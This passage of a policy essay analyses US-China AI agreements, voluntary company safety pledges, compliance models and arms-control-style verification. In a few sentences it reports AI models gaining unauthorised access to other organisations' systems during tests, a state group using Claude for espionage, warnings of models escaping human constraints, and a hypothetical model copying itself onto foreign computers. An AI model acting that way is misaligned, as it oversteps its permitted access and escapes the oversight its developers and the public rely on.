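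There is less evidence about China's intentions. Dodge and Hochberg say that China has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to stop other countries from enforcing them. But their examples of cheating on arms control are German and Soviet, not Chinese. American law is also a weaker constraint than they suggest. Many treaties bind American companies only after Congress passes a law to carry them out, and the Senate can attach conditions when it approves a treaty, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

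The two explanations of China's motives also lead to different conclusions. If China wants a treaty because it would slow the Americans, China has something to lose by cheating, since the United States would probably stop observing the treaty once it found out. The Soviet Union was in this position over whaling. Such a government may well cheat, but it isn't indifferent, and its decision depends heavily on whether it expects to be caught.

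Dodge and Hochberg think that others would not find out if a state broke an AI agreement. They write that computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity are what matter in AI, and they believe inspectors cannot check or cap any of these. They would rather the United States deny China the inputs it needs through strict export controls on chips, cloud access, software and even the movement of skilled people. They cite estimates that American control over these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years.

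Denying chips to China requires officials to track the same chips that inspectors supposedly could not count, and by their own account officials have not done this well. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. (Dodge and Hochberg say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the part of their article that contains these examples.) Denial still has one advantage over a treaty, because an exporter can refuse a sale without China's consent, whereas an inspector needs permission to enter a Chinese data centre.

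### What the two governments will sign

The Trump administration is unlikely to offer China a demanding treaty. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about sixty countries, including China, signed. A year later, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) included "the rejection of global governance" in its account of the administration's message in New Delhi. In November 2026, President Trump repeated in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

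The administration does sign texts that commit it to very little. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contained no concrete commitments. The first declaration in the series, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, had 28 signatories and was also non-binding. It concentrated on safety, while MeriTalk notes that the New Delhi text stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". In 2026 the G20 countries, including China, also endorsed American-backed principles that advise governments not to create new agencies to regulate AI.

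China's record is mixed as well. It signed the declarations at the Bletchley and Paris summits, but did not join the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In February 2026, neither China nor the United States joined a declaration on military AI that 35 of the 85 countries present accepted. Both governments have joined some agreements, but neither has yet accepted a rule that would make it give up something it plans to do.

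Chinese leaders talk about the danger more than American leaders do. At the White House in September 2026, President Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Dodge and Hochberg regard such language as a tactic. They point out that China's prime minister proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, which they see as a rival to the American and British institutes that test models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty targets. This is evidence that China will use AI for espionage, but it is weaker evidence about whether China would keep a limit on training, because governments that spy on each other have also kept arms treaties with each other.

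Chinese officials may be more candid with each other than with foreigners. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The journal's main readers are party officials, so the essay is harder to dismiss as a diplomatic gesture.

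China also has AI laws. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public many generative AI services, and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for closer monitoring of AI risks. In November of that year, the economic planning agency said China would speed up further AI legislation and set safety standards covering a system's whole life. Much of the existing regulation is meant to control what chatbots write about politics, which has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it shows that the Chinese state can make its AI companies obey. If a large Chinese developer broke a treaty limit, other countries would have good reason to suspect that the government had allowed it.

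### An incident channel between rivals

The most concrete AI agreement between the United States and China is a promise to warn each other of significant AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an American proposal for such warnings before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", but he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for these warnings (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A Chinese statement welcomed the dialogue (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’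 for advancing AI*, 2026).

Each government published its own version of the agreement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two versions match almost word for word, except that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed on the American term. The disagreement over the name is trivial, but the governments will also need to agree on what counts as an incident, which will be much harder.

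In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He added that they would keep competing (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

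A crisis channel between governments is useful only if one side sends a warning and the other answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from the US defence secretary. A government might report its own AI incident when the danger could spread, because it would need help. This could happen if a model had copied itself onto foreign computers. The government would have much less reason to report a failure that revealed a secret training run.

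Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence, but not what the word meant. The report is hard to reconcile with Trump's rejection of global rules on the same day, unless the guardrails are very slight or purely bilateral. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers far more decisions, but "involved" could mean anything from a general weighing the evidence to an operator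 pressing a button.

Relations were friendly in Shenzhen, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The United States had tightened its limits on chip sales to China just before the summit, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. Washington is trying to cooperate with China on AI risk while denying it the means to catch up. The two policies can coexist, but together they could easily lead Beijing to suspect that an American safety proposal is another way of holding China back. Dodge and Hochberg have almost the same suspicion about Chinese proposals.

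### How companies kept their earlier pledges

Companies have made more specific promises than governments have. In July 2023 seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and publish reports on what the models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

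Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for answers in documents the companies published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its documents contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

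The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score on this measure was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some commitments also suited some companies badly, since several signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to guard. The study measures what outsiders could confirm, so a company that had done nothing would look the same as one that had done the work without disclosing it, which is itself a serious problem. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the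 commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies carried them out.

The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and may already have been doing much of what they promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment. This would help with the selection problem that also affects research on treaties, though companies would be tempted to exaggerate.

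The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a more demanding pledge. Its signatories, eventually twenty companies, promised to define in advance the level at which risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that level. By the next summit, in February 2025, each was to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty still had not published one by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories it names (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI).

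The other five companies that missed the deadline were not Chinese. The Chinese firms did worse, but three companies are too few to support a general conclusion. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most important developers, never signed.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what the twelve companies that did publish frameworks had promised, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

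These scores rate what the frameworks say, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. The frameworks give companies a lot of discretion. Many say only that the company "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. Companies can also change a commitment instead of breaking it, and some had weakened theirs in later versions without clearly explaining why.

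Under several frameworks, companies also judge risk partly by what their competitors are doing. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards decline across the industry, with each company citing the others as justification. A company that reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival does is worried about falling behind, which is different from not caring about safety.

These promises are starting to gain some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation. That fine would be negligible to a company spending billions on training. The law could also encourage vague promises, because they are safer to make than precise ones.

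### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's main response to a series of AI safety failures in 2026 was another voluntary pledge. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that they help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and should make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive reports from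 all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The concern about hacking arose because Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties, though it mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

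The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to set up its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment to board review is weaker: companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review their compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

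This is an improvement on 2023 because the public will be able to tell whether companies have kept some of their promises, such as hiring an auditor by New Year. The government also met the companies to agree on dates. The managerial school recommends this kind of follow-up, which the 2023 commitments lacked.

The steps after hiring are much less certain. No deadline requires the auditors to finish or the companies to publish the findings. Each company chooses its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, but it at least has professional rules and courts to punish the worst failures.

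The accord also puts no limit on what a company may train. In the enforcement school's terms it is fairly shallow, though less so for some companies than for others. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks they examined had nothing on internal audit, so a real audit could require considerable change at some companies. The accord would be more useful as preparation for a stricter agreement than as a restraint in itself, because inspectors cannot verify controls that a company has never set up or recorded.

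### Companies that ask for binding rules

Some people in the industry want more than self-policing. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development done by AI. The signatories do not control their employers, but some have skills the companies would find hard to replace.

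In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In November, Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so his plan is far less restrictive than the proposed treaty to halt superintelligence.

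Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually describes a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to control, but here the charge is that leading companies want rules that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. The charge deserves to be taken seriously because compliance has fixed costs that weigh more on small firms, and Anthropic has a lot at stake commercially. Basu reports that its leaked prospectus for a stock market listing set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

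The waiting period is poor evidence of self-interest, however, because it would apply to companies that have just built a much stronger model, and Anthropic expects to be one of them. Whether regulation favoured the leading companies would depend on how it was drafted. A rule that applied only above a high threshold would mostly burden them, while a licence required of every developer would protect them from competition. American chemical manufacturers' support for the Chemical Weapons Convention showed that rules can be useful even when companies back them out of self-interest.

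A better reason for doubt is that executives risk little by asking for a law while the government opposes one. The same executives have continued to build more powerful models. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may not have been much of a sacrifice, since the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Calls for regulation would be stronger evidence if a company had given up something valuable to support them, or had agreed in advance to follow a specific rule once its main rivals did.

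### Who would refuse whatever their rivals did?

Some actors refuse limits because they fear their rivals would not comply, while others would refuse even if they knew their rivals would comply. The two can look identical from outside, but a simple calculation shows why they need different treatment.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to observe a training limit and thinks its rival will observe it with probability *q*. Let *B* be the value to the developer if both observe the limit, and *W* the value if it breaks the limit while the rival observes it, and so wins a lead. Let *R* be the value of a race in which neither observes it, and *A* the value of observing it alone. The developer does better by observing the limit if

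*q* × (*B* − *W*) > (1 − *q*) × (*R* − *A*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 4, *W* is 3, *R* is 2 and *A* is 0. The developer would rather share a safe slowdown than win a dangerous race, but it will observe the limit only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above two-thirds. If its estimate is lower, better ways to check compliance could change its decision by raising *q*. Now suppose *W* is 5 because the developer values a lead more than shared safety. The left side is then never positive, so the developer races even if it is certain that its rival will not. Inspecting the rival would not change its decision, so other members would have to reduce *W* with penalties or deny the developer the chips it needs.

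The companies that call for binding rules, and those whose frameworks refer to competitors, appear to be afraid of slowing down alone. Binding rules would apply to their rivals too. But a company might also call for such rules to get credit for caution without giving anything up. Fear of rivals does not explain why some Seoul signatories openly broke their promise by missing their deadline, since publishing a document would not have lost them a lead over anyone. Neglect or a lack of staff might explain it.

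The present US administration looks more like the second kind. It prefers to stay outside global rules, and in September Trump said he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Inspections of Chinese data centres would not satisfy that wish. Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to keep its technical superiority, so proof of Chinese compliance would answer only their other objection, that China would cheat. Still, the administration proposed the incident channel itself, which suggests that it will accept arrangements that do not slow American companies down. The US position could also change with the next president. The United States signed at Bletchley under one administration and refused in Paris under the next, so other governments have to worry about American withdrawal as well as Chinese cheating.

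China's attitude to compliance is the hardest to judge. The sceptics expect it to violate agreements secretly. Its public support for coordination fits equally well with wanting mutual restraint and with wanting to slow the leader. If China caught up, it would give up more by accepting a shared limit, and its enthusiasm might fade. Whether China let foreign inspectors see how its largest data centres were being used, in return for the same access to American ones, would be better evidence of its intentions than any speech. Both governments would find such inspections hard to accept, and if the United States refused, China's intentions would remain as unclear as before.

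## Making cheating a bad choice for members

An agreement can work without anyone knowing a member's real intentions, as long as cheating would leave that member worse off. A heavy penalty could make it so, but inspectors make mistakes, and a penalty heavy enough to deter cheats may also keep out honest developers who fear a false accusation.

### Follow the rules, cheat or stay out

Suppose a developer can join an agreement and follow its rules, join and secretly break them, or stay outside. Its decision depends on seven quantities:

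- *V* is what membership is worth to the developer.
- *C* is the cost of following the rules.
- *G* is the additional gain from secretly breaking them.
- *H* is the cost of hiding a violation.
- *F* is the loss from a sanction, such as a fine or the loss of a licence or a market.
- *p* is the chance of a sanction if the developer cheats.
- *e* is the chance of a sanction if it is honest, since enforcers can err.

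Following the rules pays *V* − *C* − *e* × *F*. Cheating pays *V* + *G* − *H* − *p* × *F*. Staying outside pays 0. A cheat and an honest member both get *V*, so it drops out of the comparison between them, and honesty pays better if

(*p* − *e*) × *F* > *C* + *G* − *H*.

The left side is how much more a cheat should expect to lose in sanctions than an honest member. The right side is what a cheat gains, which is the avoided cost of compliance plus the extra benefit, minus the cost of concealment. Joining honestly is better than staying outside if *V* is greater than *C* + *e* × *F*. Making membership more valuable therefore attracts developers, but it does not keep them honest unless the other members can take that value away from a cheat, in which case the value also counts towards *F*.

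In a hypothetical example where *C* is $10 billion, *G* is $15 billion and *H* is $5 billion, a member gains $20 billion by cheating, before any sanction.

| Chance of sanctioning a cheat (*p*) | Chance of sanctioning an honest member (*e*) | *F* must exceed | *V* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 44 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 400 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 222 | 12 |

When members punish only one cheat in ten, the penalty has to be nine times as large as when they punish half. An honest developer then expects to lose 20 from being punished by mistake, so it joins only if membership is worth more than 30. In the last row, members still punish only one cheat in ten but make fewer mistakes, and joining is as attractive as in the first row. In both of those rows, a cheat is ten times as likely to be punished as an honest member. Honest developers stay away more because members can't reliably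 tell them from cheats than because penalties are high.

*p* is the chance of a sanction, which is lower than the chance of detection if members hesitate to act. If inspectors caught four in five cheats but members punished only one in eight of those caught, *p* would be 0.1.

Membership probably becomes more valuable as the agreement covers more of the world's AI capacity. If *V* were 50 times the share of capacity that the agreement covers and can credibly check, an honest developer would join only once that share reached 60 percent in the second row, and about 24 percent in the other rows. This very simple model describes one developer making one decision, whereas a real member would also consider how others would treat it in later years.

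### If the penalty means nothing

If sanctions do not matter to the developer at all, *F* is 0. The left side of the condition is then 0 however good the inspectors are, and honesty is the better choice only if *H* is greater than *C* + *G*. In the example, *H* is 5 and *C* + *G* is 25, so the developer would cheat even if inspectors caught every cheat.

Members could still lower *C* by paying some of the cost of compliance, as the managerial school recommends. But even if compliance were free, the developer would gain 15 from cheating and lose only 5 by hiding it, so members would also have to raise *H* or lower *G*. Inspection raises *H*, because a developer that has to work in secret needs hidden sites and staff who keep quiet. Denial lowers *G*, because a developer without enough chips for a forbidden training run gains nothing by attempting one.

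Few actors are indifferent to every possible loss, so before concluding that *F* is 0, members should check whether they have chosen a penalty that this government doesn't mind. Assad ignored the loss of Syria's vote in The Hague but responded to the threat of air strikes.

### Deterring a secret advance

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that both pause the development of more capable AI while continuing safety research. Either can secretly resume development. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the two race.

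In Gan's example, a shared pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered lead 3.2 and a race 1.0. If *x* is the chance that cheating is discovered and leads to a race, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − *x*) + 1.0 × *x* on average. Although each country would prefer an unanswered lead to a shared pause, cheating is no better than pausing once *x* reaches about 32 percent.

The threat to restart is credible because waiting while a rival advances is worth only 0.6. But carrying it out is dangerous. Gan assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do, so restarting after a rival cheats doubles the risk from 20 to 40 percent. The required chance of discovery also depends on what a government expects to win, and would rise to 83 percent if an unanswered lead were worth 10 instead of 3.2.

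Deterrence also weakens as the pause goes on. Both countries keep acquiring chips, so a secret programme launched later advances faster. Gan calculates that a follower who started cheating when the pause began would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, but only 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started two years later. Inspectors therefore have to find cheating sooner, which costs more, and after about 19 months the two countries would no longer find the agreement worth the expense. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needed two months to restart after an alarm, the limit would fall to about 11 months.

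These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration and on the assumption that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out a three-year pause while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced level first. We can be more confident in the general point that an inspection schedule that is adequate when a pause begins may be too slow two years later, even if nobody has cheated.

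### What could be checked, and by whom

Proposals for agreements between rivals rely heavily on verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs. Verification is central to their plan because the two governments do not trust each other.

Governments first have to turn a broad promise into claims that someone can check. Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, gives examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. One is that a set of computers is running a specific model that has passed certain tests. Another is that training uses the agreed code and data. Some tools work for only one claim, so engineers need to know early which claims governments care about most.

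On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint US-Chinese report by Shih, Song and colleagues. They discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

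Oversight is the most familiar approach, since it relies on auditors, inspectors and insiders. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the European Union, the United States and China already have laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies conduct audits. These audits partly depend on companies' self-reporting, which the brief warns does not replace outside checks. A foreign government would also have little reason to trust an audit by its rival's officials. *Local detours on a narrow path* observes that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. But it notes that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors already work alongside Chinese agencies in China's civil nuclear sector. So China has accepted foreign inspectors, though at sites probably less sensitive than its leading AI laboratories.

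The UN brief also recommends protecting whistleblowers. Insiders revealed more about the Soviet germ programme than satellites did. But whistleblowers would probably expose American breaches more often than Chinese ones, since secrets are harder to keep in the United States.

Proof-based verification would replace some of this access with mathematics. As Lawfare explains, one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other the result, with evidence that the right program ran on the right data. This way, a developer might prove that its training stayed under a limit without revealing how it trained the model. The most ambitious version, a zero-knowledge proof, reveals nothing except that the claim is true. These proofs are not yet practical enough to be the first choice for large data centres. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats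 them as a fallback, to use "if and when they mature".

That design relies mainly on equipment that gathers evidence inside the data centre. Devices called network taps copy the traffic between machines. The developer commits to a set of records before it knows which ones the evaluators will examine. The evaluators then check a random sample on computers with no outside connection, so that secrets cannot leak. Sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1 percent of the records were false, a random check of 300 would find at least one false record about 95 percent of the time.

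The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes installing single-purpose hardware in data centres and building a separate centre, verified by both sides, to run private computations. Little of this equipment has been shown in testing to withstand a hostile government. This approach is therefore less mature than ordinary inspection, but inspectors could learn far more from it than from touring a server hall.

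For an unwilling member, the most important difference between verification methods may be whether it can refuse them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods on this basis. National technical means, such as satellite images, need little or no access. Other methods need the suspected country's approval or special rules about hardware. A government that wants to cheat cannot stop satellites from passing overhead. It can turn inspectors away, but the refusal would at least be visible.

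*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI development would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. It recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will.

### Openness can endanger the inspected state

Even a government that plans to comply may refuse inspection. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

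*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections reveal information useful for an attack. Inspectors who confirm that a base contains no forbidden weapons, for example, also learn how to attack it. According to the paper, fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

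In their model, a state can pay a cost *k* to try to arm, and succeeds in any one period with probability *s*. Success becomes public at once. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability *t*. Let *S* be the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, *N* what new weapons would add to the state's position compared with being caught and punished, and *d* the discount factor. An agreement without inspectors is possible only if

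*d* × [*s* + *t* × (1 − *s*)] × *S* ≥ *d* × *s* × *N* − *k*.

The left side is the reward a cheat should expect to lose, and the right side is what it should expect to gain. Inspectors increase *t*, which makes the condition easier to meet. But they may also weaken the inspected state in a future war or arms race, and if they weaken it enough, the other side will be tempted to break the deal and exploit that weakness. If every level of access reveals either too little or too much, the two sides can't make a deal, even though one would save them both money.

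Coe and Vaynman test this on arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections because they would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. The main success was in limiting large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Coe and Vaynman overstate how well this method worked when they use the word "reliably", since the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

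They also argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. Iraq was hiding a biological weapons programme until 1995, so this can fully explain the obstruction only after that year. The explanation matters for those later years because other governments took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

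The trade-off is worse for technology with both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and what they see is more likely to include unrelated secrets when integration is high.

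Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, and states have limited them several times. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but the technology is still specialised, so many governments have tolerated intensive inspection of it. Warships and aircraft are widespread but recognisable, and limits on them have relied on intelligence or restricted access. The worst combination is technology that is widespread and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, which Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". States reached agreements on almost none of these technologies, which include drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons.

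A large AI training cluster is easy to spot because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, but the same cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, spies and the armed forces. Daley writes that an inspector checking whether a training run stayed under a limit could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do security work. Analysing the data with AI can reveal still more, even if the data looked harmless when the inspected country handed it over.

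Daley proposes a system that separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the inspected country confirm what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six limited tasks. Daley admits it is conjecture whether this would work against a hostile intelligence service.

But this trade-off can change. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible.

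### What kind of inspectors states have accepted

The Alva Myrdal Centre's database also shows who carried out inspections under earlier treaties. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses it to compare 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

Countries in two-party treaties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution in 47.4 percent of cases, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. Large groups cannot easily organise hundreds of mutual visits, and an accused state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral inspector's report as politically motivated.

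International institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 sites. But only treaties between two countries banned interfering with the other side's satellites and sensors (ten clauses) or concealing things from them (seven).

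Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, which would continuously monitor signs such as power use, chip exports and cloud activity, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. However, their figures only show what states agreed to and don't measure how well it caught cheating. For an agreement between only the United States and China, the same figures suggest mutual inspection. The best argument for a wider body is that some chips are in other countries, and neither the United States nor China could speak for those countries' governments.

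Staffing would also be difficult. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Higher salaries could solve this, since two hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, far less than the companies spend on chips. It is harder to keep inspectors independent of an industry that would like to hire them. Inspectors would also have to revise their procedures constantly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical inspectors still largely use rules from 1997.

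### What monitoring can miss

Checks at a declared data centre reveal little about undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that an agreement must control any computing capacity large enough to break it. Members must therefore prevent anyone from acquiring chips outside the system, find any capacity already outside it, and keep the capacity inside from escaping. The agreement can still fail if members do only two of these well.

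Checking compliance with a compute limit gets harder if dangerous models come to need less compute, because more developers can then build one and each needs less equipment. The limit can also become outdated even if everyone obeys it. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, and some models gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Inspectors could then truthfully report full compliance while the danger increased.

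Timing matters as much as detection. A 1989 American assessment of the START treaty, which Gan cites, treated collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. AI makes it much harder to have countermeasures ready in time. A missile that inspectors find late is still in one place, and its owner can destroy it under supervision. But Daley writes that discovery "provides information, not a warning" once a developer has trained a forbidden model and copied it.

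No instrument can determine how much remaining doubt is acceptable. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification to argue that "adequate" verification is a political judgement, and that opponents of an agreement can cite any imaginable violation as proof that it cannot be verified. Coe and Vaynman give politics a smaller role, arguing that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy mainly because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous to accept. If they are right, monitoring that reveals fewer secrets would win over many sceptics, but Daley expects some opponents to respond by raising their demands.

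### Responses members could carry out

Detection deters cheating only if consequences follow, and sceptics doubt that they would. NIPP (2026), from the think tank where Michaela Dodge works, argues that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the arms control process. The weak American response to Japan's oversized warships supports this view. But the United States did act over the Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar, withholding progress on other agreements until the Soviets gave way.

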